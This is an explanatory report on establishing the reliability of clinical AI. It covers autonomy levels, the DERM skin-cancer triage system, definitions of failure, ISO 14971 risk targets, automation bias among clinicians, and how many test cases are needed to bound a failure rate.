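# Establishing the Reliability of Clinical AI: Validation Trials, Monitoring After Release and Prediction of Failure Rates

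## Clinical AI, autonomy and what counts as a failure

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning, including large language models, to diagnose, triage, advise on treatment or carry out other clinical tasks. Developers fit it to large collections of past examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so they can't tell from the code how often it will fail and have to test it, then monitor it in use. In most cases a clinician still makes the decision, but a few systems now act without one. Autonomy is the extent to which a deployed system acts before a clinician has checked its decision. How much autonomy is reasonable depends largely on the system's failure rate and how well that rate is known.

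### One system, three uses

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) is a skin-cancer system from the British company Skin Analytics. Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) use it for patients whose general practitioner has referred them urgently with a suspicious mole or patch of skin. A member of staff photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and the software labels it as a type of cancer, a pre-cancerous condition, an atypical mole or benign. A lesion with features of more than one type gets the more severe label, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE, which advises the NHS on what to adopt, has allowed DERM's use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

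Sometimes an AI's label is advice to a clinician. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) follows the first 1,230 lesions that a Manchester dermatology service assessed with DERM. For 711 of them, the label went into the record, and a dermatologist then examined the patient's skin and decided what to do.

When DERM proposed discharging a patient, the same service had a dermatologist review the images before the discharge took effect. This check, known as a second read, lets a clinician stop a decision made by the software.

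Other hospitals have dropped the check. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reported results from two hospital sites where 8,391 patients went through an autonomous pathway. Patients with a benign label were discharged without a clinician seeing their images, while suspicious lesions went to a remote dermatologist. After exclusions, the software alone discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. The system had Class III certification, the strictest European class for medical devices. Skin Analytics (2026) describes DERM as the only AI certified in that class for autonomous use. The company announced in October 2026 that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would begin using DERM that autumn.

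### Two scales of autonomy

In 2020 Bitterman and colleagues at Harvard adapted the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars for medical AI. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five levels: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The group's short statement, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, presents the scale as a model of risk, meant to guide regulation and clinical evaluation. A system's level depends on who watches for medical events and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrow the medical field and the population are. Under conditional automation, for example, the software acts and a clinician stands by as backup. Under full automation, the software works alone in any medical setting, which the group thought unlikely to be safe in the near term.

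Systems can be hard to place on the scale. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* puts IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes, at full automation. High automation seems a better fit because IDx-DR works without a specialist but does only one task in one group of patients.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute, or PHTI, published a four-level scale in February 2026, after a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and US federal agencies. It uses blood-pressure treatment as its example:

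- **Level 1, assistive:** a device displays blood-pressure trends and the clinician decides whether to change the medication.
- **Level 2, semi-autonomous:** the software recommends a change, and a clinician must approve it.
- **Level 3, supervised autonomy:** the software tells the patient to change the dose, following an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety threshold.
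- **Level 4, full autonomy:** the software starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight.

PHTI found that most existing blood-pressure products were at levels 1 and 2, and it called level 4 hypothetical. However, Utah has approved a pilot in which software renews routine prescriptions by itself.

DERM with a second read is level 2, because nothing happens until a clinician agrees. Autonomous discharge is harder to place, because the service as a whole looks like level 3, since suspicious lesions still reach a dermatologist, but it is level 4 for a patient whose lesion DERM classes as benign. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which covers robots as well as software, recommends reporting separately what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input and who holds authority over it, because a single label hides such differences.

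### Autonomy belongs to the arrangement

DERM can move between these uses without changes to its code, so *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026) treats autonomy as a property of the deployed system rather than the model. People may still take the images, pass on the results, arrange referrals and deal with exceptions. Researchers running a trial need to describe those roles and state who can override or suspend the system.

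NHS England's policy on DERM, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read by a dermatologist and to move to autonomous use once they have local confidence in how they run it. For patients with black or brown skin, it recommends keeping the second read throughout the three years. A hospital that follows this advice may therefore let DERM discharge a white patient on its own but require a dermatologist's agreement to discharge a black patient.

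AI also has different roles in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one trial, MASAI, in which software determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram and also gave them decision support. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the software was an independent third reader whose results the radiologists could not see. A software error would therefore reach the patient by a different route in each trial.

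Having a professional review the AI's output also changes the measured performance. Drawing on an external assessment, NICE reported that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, adding a professional's review could raise the figure to around 98%, reducing missed cancers from five in a hundred to about two. Participants in the PHTI workshop concluded that evidence should cover the full workflow, including devices and human oversight.

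### Case, failure and harm

A case is one occasion on which the system must produce an output, such as when it must label a lesion. A failure is an output, or a missing output, that breaches a stated clinical requirement, whether or not it causes harm. Harm is injury to the patient, including injury from delay or needless treatment.

Whether DERM failed depends on what it was required to do. In 318 biopsied lesions with no prior human review, Earnshaw and colleagues found that its label matched the exact diagnosis 28.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. DERM therefore failed in more than two-thirds of these cases if it was required to name the disease, but only rarely if it was required to get cancers seen by a dermatologist. Some of the wrong labels result from a deliberate rule of choosing the more severe diagnosis.

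One patient in the study shows that whether an error causes harm can depend on what the hospital does with the software's label. DERM labelled an invasive melanoma as actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage that can become cancerous. The error did no evident harm because Manchester sent patients with that label to clinic anyway, where a dermatologist examined the lesion. Earnshaw and colleagues point out that a hospital could instead give actinic keratosis low priority. The same label would then leave a melanoma to grow for months. If the patient was eventually diagnosed elsewhere and nobody looked up the old label, no record would connect the harm to the software.

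A clinical AI system can miss disease (a false negative) or flag disease in a healthy patient (a false positive). False positives cause worry, take up clinic time and sometimes lead to surgery. Both errors can occur when a clinician makes the final decision, and *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* notes that errors in decision support may have clinical consequences even then. Doctors can rely too heavily on a machine's answer, a tendency known as automation bias.

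Other failures are easier to leave out of the count:

- **Unusable inputs.** In Manchester, 208 of the 1,230 lesions, or 17%, had images unsuitable for the software. A dermatologist reviewed them, so the arrangement coped. Against a requirement to give an answer for every accepted image, each one is still a failure.
- **Omissions.** Sullivan gives the example of a doctor at a routine retinal screening who notices papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve, which software built only to find diabetic eye disease may not report. Likewise, a label for one mole says nothing about a second mole that nobody photographed.
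- **Wrongly withheld escalations.** Escalation is the handing of a case to a human. Suppose a level 3 blood-pressure system receives a reading beyond its safety threshold and adjusts the dose without alerting anyone. Even if the new dose happens to be right, the system has breached its requirement.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Judging whether an output is wrong requires a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer. Earnshaw and colleagues used histopathology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope. Their published percentages for 353 lesions correspond to the following counts.

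| | Cancer on biopsy | No cancer on biopsy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DERM's label counted as cancer | 141 | 162 | 303 |
| DERM's label counted as not cancer | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| Total | 148 | 205 | 353 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags (141 of 148, or 95.3%). Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears (43 of 205, or 21%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease (141 of 303, or 46.5%). Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are free of it (43 of 50, or 86%; the published figure is 85%).

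These numbers cover only lesions that someone found worrying enough to biopsy. Obviously benign lesions are mostly missing, which lowers specificity; NICE reported a specificity of 70% to 73% at two other NHS trusts. Cancers in patients who were sent home without a biopsy are also missing, so the true sensitivity could be lower than 95.3%.

Using a doctor's opinion as the reference standard avoids the need for a biopsy, but the doctor's mistakes become part of the standard. The protocol for *Potential of the World Health Organization's Skin NTDs App*, a study of software for neglected tropical skin diseases, uses this kind of standard. NICE had doubts about one DERM study in which a single dermatologist provided the reference diagnosis for every lesion without a biopsy.

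Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. Cancer was present in 42% of the Manchester biopsies but, according to NICE, in only about 6% of urgent referrals. If 60 of 1,000 referred patients have cancer, software with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity catches 57 cancers and misses 3. It clears 658 of the 940 patients without cancer and flags the other 282. Its negative predictive value is now 658 out of 661, or 99.5%. Skin Analytics gives the same figure in its claim that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". A negative predictive value of 99.5% is therefore compatible with missing one cancer in twenty. A program that called every lesion benign would find no cancers but would still be right for 94% of these patients.

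The failure rate is the share of cases that end in failure, for a stated population, setting and software version. If only a missed cancer counts as a failure, the rate in this example is 3 in 1,000 referrals, or 0.3%. Among the 60 patients with cancer, it is 5%. If false alarms also count, the rate per referral is 28.5%. All three figures are correct, but a failure rate means very little unless its requirement and denominator are stated. The rate can also change over time as patients or cameras change, which is one form of drift.

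Reliability is the probability of handling a stated number of cases under stated conditions without a failure. If each case has the same failure probability *p*, and failures are independent, reliability over *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.3%, the chance of no missed cancer is 74% over 100 referrals and about 5% over 1,000. Software failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since a fixed algorithm can repeat the same mistake on every similar image.

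### What an average can hide

Suppose a system fails in 1% of 9,800 patients and in 15% of a smaller group of 200. It fails 98 times in the first group and 30 times in the second, an overall rate of 1.3%. Although the system is right almost 99% of the time, patients in the smaller group have fifteen times the risk of a failure that everyone else has.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested what would happen in Norwegian breast screening if the 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores counted as negative. Those roughly 712,000 examinations included 732 with cancer, so the negative label would have been right 99.9% of the time. That average doesn't show that the label would have missed only 1.8% of the cancers radiologists found at screening but 34.5% of interval cancers, which come to light between screening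 rounds. Some interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier mammogram, so even a better reader could not have avoided all of these misses.

The concern about DERM is that it may be less accurate on darker skin. NICE noted that one of the main studies included no people with black skin and that in another they made up 1%. An overall sensitivity from such studies is in effect a figure for white patients. The company's newer data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the numbers were small.

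### What goes when the check goes

A second read by a dermatologist can catch cancers that the AI missed, but it also leads to many appointments and biopsies. Dermatologists remotely reviewed DERM's labels for 311 patients in Manchester and called in 80, of whom 35 had a biopsy. Four had cancers that DERM had labelled benign: three basal cell carcinomas, which seldom spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which can. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that removing human validation may be premature, though their study covered only one centre over three months. The British Association of Dermatologists similarly recommended that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there is further evidence, as quoted in The Independent's 2025 article *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. However, requiring that input can also delay care because waits for dermatologists are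 long.

The study could count the four cancers only because a dermatologist had looked at the images and disagreed with the software. In the example of 1,000 referrals, a second read that lifts sensitivity from 95% to 98% catches about two of the three cancers that the software misses, and someone can then record and investigate those failures. Without the second read, all three patients go home with advice to watch the lesion, and the hospital learns of the mistake only if they come back and somebody traces the earlier label. For the 8,391 patients on the autonomous pathway, HealthDay reported that false negatives were rare and that researchers identified no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". That is encouraging, but a slow-growing cancer may take longer than the follow-up to become apparent. If a hospital removes the second read and then hears of no failures, it cannot tell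 from that alone whether the software is making few mistakes or whether the hospital has lost its main way of finding them.

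## How low a failure rate higher autonomy requires

Before a hospital lets software discharge patients without a second read, someone has to set a limit on its failure rate. It is best to do this before testing starts, because developers who have seen the results may be tempted to set the limit just above the observed failure rate. SIST's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of an international guide to machine learning in medical devices, gives a similar reason for fixing a product's acceptance criteria at the concept stage.

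### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

The usual model for the calculation is ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, which defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Van Vroonhoven sets out the steps in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. A manufacturer lists the situations in which the device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the results with limits fixed in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the design, adds a protective measure or, failing that, warns users.

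The probability of harm is the chance that a dangerous situation arises multiplied by the chance that it then injures someone. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), a national edition of the standard's official guide, illustrates this with a damaged wire inside an electrical device. The chance that a user opens the cover onto a live wire is 1 in 100,000, and 1 in 1,000 of those users dies, so the chance of death is 1 in 100 million.

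The danger from clinical AI usually comes from a failure. The highest acceptable failure rate is the tolerable rate of a harm divided by the chance that a failure causes that harm. The table calculates this rate, using invented figures, for software that discharges patients with skin lesions.

| Failure | Harm and severity | Chance that the failure causes the harm | Tolerable harms per 100,000 patients | Tolerable failures per 100,000 patients |
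|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Melanoma labelled benign | Death (fatal) | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Basal cell carcinoma labelled benign | Larger operation (serious) | 20% | 20 | 100 |
| Benign lesion labelled suspicious | Needless biopsy (minor) | 25% | 5,000 | 20,000 |

If 1,000 of the 100,000 patients have a melanoma, the software may miss 10 of them, so it needs 99% sensitivity for melanoma. If 4,000 have a basal cell carcinoma, it needs 97.5% sensitivity for that cancer. When nobody knows how often a failure leads to harm, the guide lets manufacturers assume that it always does. The limit for melanoma would then be one miss per 100,000 patients, and the required sensitivity would rise to 99.9%.

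A single accuracy target would be much weaker than separate limits for each grade of severity, because it would let a developer make up for 100 extra missed melanomas by removing 100 false alarms. The table allows 20,110 failures in total, which is an accuracy of about 80%. Software that missed 110 melanomas, caught every basal cell carcinoma and raised 20,000 false alarms would have the same accuracy, but we would expect 11 deaths instead of one. Van Vroonhoven also advises manufacturers to look at all the remaining risks together at the end, since several small risks can add up to a large one.

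### What the standard leaves to judgement

ISO 14971 sets no figure for acceptable risk. The manufacturer's senior management writes a policy for setting the limits that takes account of regulations, other standards, the current state of the art and the concerns of patients and clinicians. The standard gives no reason to set the limit in the table above at one death per 100,000 patients rather than five or none. The guide includes a sample scale on which "frequent" harm starts at 1 in 1,000 and "improbable" harm is rarer than 1 in a million, but companies can choose other bands and can count harm per use, per device, per hour or across a population.

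The guide also lists software failure among the risks that are hard to quantify, since a fault can stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs arises. If a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, the guide advises judging the risk by severity alone. Developers of diagnostic software are in a somewhat better position, because they can run it on a sample of patients and count the failures. A larger sample supports stronger conclusions, but the count provides little evidence about patients unlike those in the sample.

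The supplement on machine learning that ISO published in June (ISO, 2026) excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the supplement for its list of hazards, which includes overtrust, but criticizes it for rarely specifying how much risk manufacturers should worry about or how to measure it.

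### What the clinician's check is worth

Another way to set a target is to ask how good the software would have to be to replace the clinician who checks it. Suppose that a disease has prevalence *p*, the software has sensitivity *s*, and the clinician catches a share *c* of the cases that the software misses. The share of all patients whose disease gets past both is:

*p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)

If 1% of 100,000 patients have the disease (*p* = 1%) and the software detects 90% of cases (*s* = 90%), it misses 100 of the 1,000 cases. A clinician who catches a fraction *c* of these reduces the misses to 40 if *c* is 60% and to 80 if *c* is 20%. To miss as few cases without a clinician, the software would need a sensitivity of *s* + *c*(1 − *s*), which is 96% when *c* is 60% and 92% when *c* is 20%. NICE's figures for DERM, a sensitivity of 95% alone and about 98% with a professional's review, also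 imply a *c* of about 60%.

Clinicians also overrule software when it is right. If they dismiss a share *o* of the cases it correctly flags, they add *pso* misses per patient. With *o* = 2%, the better clinician misses 18 of the 900 patients whose disease the software found, and total misses rise from 40 to 58. With *o* = 3%, the weaker clinician's total is 107, more than the 100 the software would miss alone.

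Review therefore reduces misses only if *o*, the rate of mistaken overrides, is below *c*(1 − *s*)/*s*. This limit falls as the software's sensitivity rises. With *c* = 60%, it is 6.7% for software with 90% sensitivity but only 0.6% for software with 99%.

This argument for removing the clinician applies only where the software would also act on its positive results. On DERM's autonomous pathway, a dermatologist still sees every suspicious lesion and can wrongly dismiss one, so the target in the example would stay at about 96%. If the software also started treatment, no clinician would correct its false alarms. At 70% specificity, it would flag 29,700 of the 99,000 healthy patients, so the hospital would need a separate limit on needless treatment.

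### How many errors clinicians catch

A *c* of about 60% looks realistic for radiologists who read scans without seeing the software's answer. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined what would happen if software ruled out mammograms it classified as low-risk. The software would have missed 223 cancers, of which radiologists in ordinary practice had caught 141, or 63%. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported a similar figure from a study in which AI missed 14% of breast cancers and radiologists judged 62% of those misses actionable.

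Radiologists perform worse when they see a wrong answer from an AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists working without the AI had a sensitivity 32% higher than those who used it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on cases with a missed cancer when they had the AI's output (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47), according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A hospital that measures *c* with clinicians working without the AI will therefore probably overestimate it.

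The lowest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. When it was correct, all three groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. Since the suggestions were simulated and 30% of the later ones were wrong, *c* could be quite different for a real product.

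In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a real language-model assistant, CORA, though on written questions. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered each question, saw CORA's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published counts also allow an estimate of *c*. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions and that the physician still reached the right answer in 31 of these, or 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, but physicians finished with a wrong answer in 67 of them, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer. They made 128 errors in total, compared with the 92 they would have made by accepting everything CORA proposed. CORA helped the physicians, but on these questions their review of its answers introduced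 more errors than it corrected.

Physicians were especially likely to abandon a correct answer when the sources looked convincing. Of those who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, 23 out of 25 kept their answer if they thought no source supported CORA's, compared with 8 out of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder.

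Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial in Pakistan among doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers kept free of errors for one group and deliberately corrupted for the other. Doctors offered the corrupted advice lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026).

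Other studies are more favourable to the clinicians:

- **Fractures in children with brittle bones.** In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the software 86 times and were right 76 times. This count leaves out any software errors that most of them shared.
- **Brain aneurysms.** In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms swayed inexperienced readers, who rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.
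- **Double reading of mammograms.** In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion if it came from AI rather than a colleague. However, they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found.
- **Lung pathology.** In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

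The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that over-reliance varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a hospital cannot safely take its value of *c* from a published study.

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how many of the software's errors its clinicians would catch. Clinicians and the software assess the same cases separately, and reviewers score both against a reference standard. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, the software is wrong in 75 and the clinicians in 95. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, but both are wrong in 15. The clinicians would therefore catch 80% of the software's errors, less than the 90.5% that their own accuracy suggests. One likely reason is that some cases are hard for both. The hospital then has to repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the software's output.

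A low *c* lowers the sensitivity that software needs for unsupervised use, which creates a perverse incentive to check its output poorly. In the earlier example, a hospital that let *c* fall from 60% to 34% would cut the required sensitivity from 96% to 93.4%. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's. A hospital should at least try that before it concludes that its clinicians add little.

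### Which yardstick to use

The current check is only one possible standard. A hospital could also compare the software with an average clinician, a specialist or the care that local patients actually receive, or it could set an absolute limit on failures. The choice can change whether the software passes. Suppose that, for the same 100,000 patients, an average clinician finds 85% of the 1,000 cases and a specialist finds 95%, but only 60% of local patients see a clinician, who is of average skill. Specialists would miss 50 cases, average clinicians 150 and local care 490. Software with 90% sensitivity would miss 100, which is fewer than average clinicians or local care would miss, but more than specialists would miss and more than a limit of 10 would allow.

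The human failure rate used as a benchmark depends on how many radiologists read each scan. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 176 confirmed brain haemorrhages. The first radiologist missed at least 24 of them, or 14%, and a second radiologist missed 8 of those 24. Software could therefore miss fewer haemorrhages than a single radiologist but still miss more than a hospital where two radiologists read every scan.

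Participants in the PHTI workshop felt strongly that clinical AI should be compared with the care patients get now. Only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines describe, and only one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control. For someone who might use a therapy chatbot, the realistic alternative may be an unskilled therapist, a consumer product that nobody has validated, or no care at all. Participants also pointed to self-driving cars, which people expect to be nearly perfect rather than merely better than human drivers. The workshop included developers and investors, who would benefit from a lower standard, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

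The existing local care against which a clinical AI is judged can have a high error rate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda in Kenya. Clinicians with a language-model assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. The absolute reductions imply that, without the assistant, reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in about half. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, versus 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians still made the decisions, so the study doesn't show that the software could work alone.

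Comparing the mammography software with present care also changes how we count its misses. Of the 223 cancers that the software would have ruled out, radiologists had missed 82, so it would have added 141 missed cancers. Another 66 cancers that radiologists had missed would have stayed in their queue. If a lighter workload helped them find half of these, the net increase in missed cancers would fall to 108. This gain is speculative, though, and a hospital shouldn't count on it without a trial.

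One objection to this yardstick is that software errors are correlated. Suppose that 100 hospitals use the same version, each sees 10,000 patients a year, and the software always mislabels a lesion that occurs in one patient in 1,000. About 1,000 people a year get the same wrong answer, and a second opinion from another hospital with the same software repeats it. Doctors don't all make the same mistake. Once someone notices the software's error, a single update can correct it everywhere, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of doctors. An average comparison with doctors therefore isn't enough, and the target should also cap failures within each important group of patients and each type of disease.

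Blame is also harder to assign when software acts autonomously. In the past, the clinician in charge has been liable for most medical technology. PHTI's participants thought that developers might have to accept liability for autonomous systems, but didn't resolve the matter. Uncertainty about liability doesn't change how many patients the software harms, so it seems a better argument for settling liability before release than for demanding a lower failure rate. But while liability is unsettled, injured patients may struggle to get compensation, and the developer has less reason to fix faults.

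A local standard could also entrench poor care if a badly served area accepted software that a teaching hospital would reject, and then stopped trying to recruit doctors. PHTI's participants suggested minimum safety requirements that tighten if adverse events increase. Amoei and colleagues want a separate, stricter limit on the failure rate in cases that could end in serious harm, set before their audit begins.

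The most defensible target probably combines a comparison with present local care, as the main test, with a limit on each of the gravest failures. The trial's design should set the non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than the comparison a system may be. A limit that is too strict can harm patients. In the area where local care misses 490 cases, rejecting software that misses 100 because the limit is 10 would leave up to 390 more people undiagnosed. But in a hospital where a clinician already catches 60% of the software's misses, letting the same software work alone would add 60 missed cases.

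## What a given number of test cases can prove

Once a hospital has set a limit on the failure rate, it has to decide how many test cases would show that the software meets that limit. Software that fails in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right, so 100 correct results are weak evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. With 299 cases, the chance drops to 5%, the usual threshold.

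### The bound after a clean run

The calculation starts from the earlier formula for reliability, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance of *n* independent cases without a failure. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 300 clean cases, the bound is 0.994%. The quick approximation 3/*n* gives 1%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

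The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that this particular software is good enough. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. If 20 developers each ran 299 cases on software that fails 1% of the time, we would expect about one to pass.

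### The price of a failure

Most real tests include some failures, and the Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to them. Its upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures in *n* cases is 5%. The table shows how many cases a tester needs at 95% confidence.

| Failures observed | To show a rate below 1% | To show a rate below 0.1% | To show a rate below 0.01% |
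|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 105,128 |

The first failure raises the number of cases needed to establish the same bound by 58%. These bounds are one-sided because the question is whether the failure rate is too high. Published intervals are usually two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, and if none of the *n* cases fails, their upper limit is about 3.7/*n*.

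A test that allows no failures will often reject good software. If the limit is a 1% failure rate and the true rate is 0.1%, the software has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 cases. If the true rate is 0.5%, it has a 78% chance. A developer who expects an occasional failure would do better to plan for 473 cases and allow one failure. Software with a true rate of 0.1% then passes 92% of the time, and software at the 1% limit passes only 5% of the time. The developer has to choose both numbers beforehand, because someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will pass bad software more than 5% of the time.

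Only cancers count towards *n* when estimating how often a system misses cancer. In Manchester, DERM missed 7 of 148 cancers. The other 205 biopsied lesions don't count because they were not cancers. The upper bound on the miss rate is 8.7%, so the observed sensitivity of 95.3% is compatible with a true sensitivity of 91.3%.

The earlier invented example required 99% sensitivity for melanoma. To show this, a developer would need to test 299 melanomas without a miss, which would take about 30,000 patients if one in 100 has melanoma. Under the stricter limit of one miss per 100,000 patients, the developer would need 2,995 melanomas without a miss, or about 300,000 patients.

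### When 3,000 cases are worth fewer

The formula is correct only if the cases are independent, resemble those the software will be used on, and have correct answers that someone can establish. Clinical tests often violate all three conditions.

Cases from the same hospital, clinician or device tend to succeed or fail together. A badly adjusted camera, for example, can spoil every image from one clinic. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect:

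1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The value of *r* is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are always the same. With 30 hospitals, 100 cases from each and an *r* of 0.02, the design effect is 2.98. The 3,000 cases then give about as much information as 1,000 independent cases, so a test with no failures shows a failure rate below 0.3%, rather than below 0.1% as it would if all 3,000 were independent.

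Taking all 3,000 cases from three hospitals is much worse. The design effect rises to 21, so the cases give only as much information as 143 independent ones. More cases from those hospitals would add very little, because the equivalent number of independent cases can never exceed 3/*r*, or 150. Adding hospitals is better, especially as a hospital outside the test may have a different failure rate.

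Testers can't estimate *r* from a run with no failures, because there are no failures to check for clustering. They have to take a value from earlier data or assume one, and even then the design effect is only a rough correction when failures are rare. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a way to calculate bounds without assuming independence. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from independence can change the result considerably.

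Clustering is extreme in video because neighbouring frames look so similar. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed software that recognises anatomy during gallbladder surgery and found that some studies count their results by frame and others by video or patient. Suppose a study has 3,000 frames from 30 operations and *r* is 0.5. The frames are then worth about 59 independent cases.

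Test cases can also be easier than the cases seen in practice. Cosma and colleagues found that difficult operations were under-represented in the data. Suppose that 10% of operations are difficult, and that the software fails in 2% of these but in only 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.21%, about twice a limit of 0.1%. In a test with the right mix of operations, it would have a 0.2% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. If only 1% of the test operations are difficult, that chance rises to 41%. A developer who collects 299 melanomas from an archive to avoid testing 30,000 patients runs the same risk, because the archive may contain mostly obvious melanomas.

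Test results give much weaker guarantees for small groups than for the whole sample. If 1% of 3,000 patients have black skin, as in one of the DERM studies, there are 30 of them. If the software makes no mistakes in the whole sample, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% overall but 9.5% for these 30 patients. Even if 6% of them had cancer, that would be only about two cases. Software that caught both could still miss as many as 78% of cancers in people with black skin.

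Testing each group separately needs many more cases and raises the chance that a group will pass by luck. If a hospital checks ten groups at 95% confidence and the software is exactly at the limit in all of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one group passes.

Finally, the reference standard may be wrong. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the software's failures, 3,000 cases with no recorded failures give an upper bound of 0.17% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. If they wrongly mark a correct output as a failure in 0.5% of cases, a perfect system will appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000. Counting those 15 as real failures gives a bound of 0.77%, so a developer relying on those reviewers could not show a rate of 0.1% for any system. Mistakes that the reviewers share with the software are worse, because they never appear as failures, however many cases the developer adds.

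The record of each failure must also show what kind of failure it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied yes-or-no decisions such as whether a car's safety monitor should intervene. They found that assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when trying to be cautious, if their data don't separate missed dangers from false alarms. If a clinical log gives only the total, three errors in 1,000 referrals could be three false alarms or three missed cancers, which in the earlier example was one cancer in every twenty.

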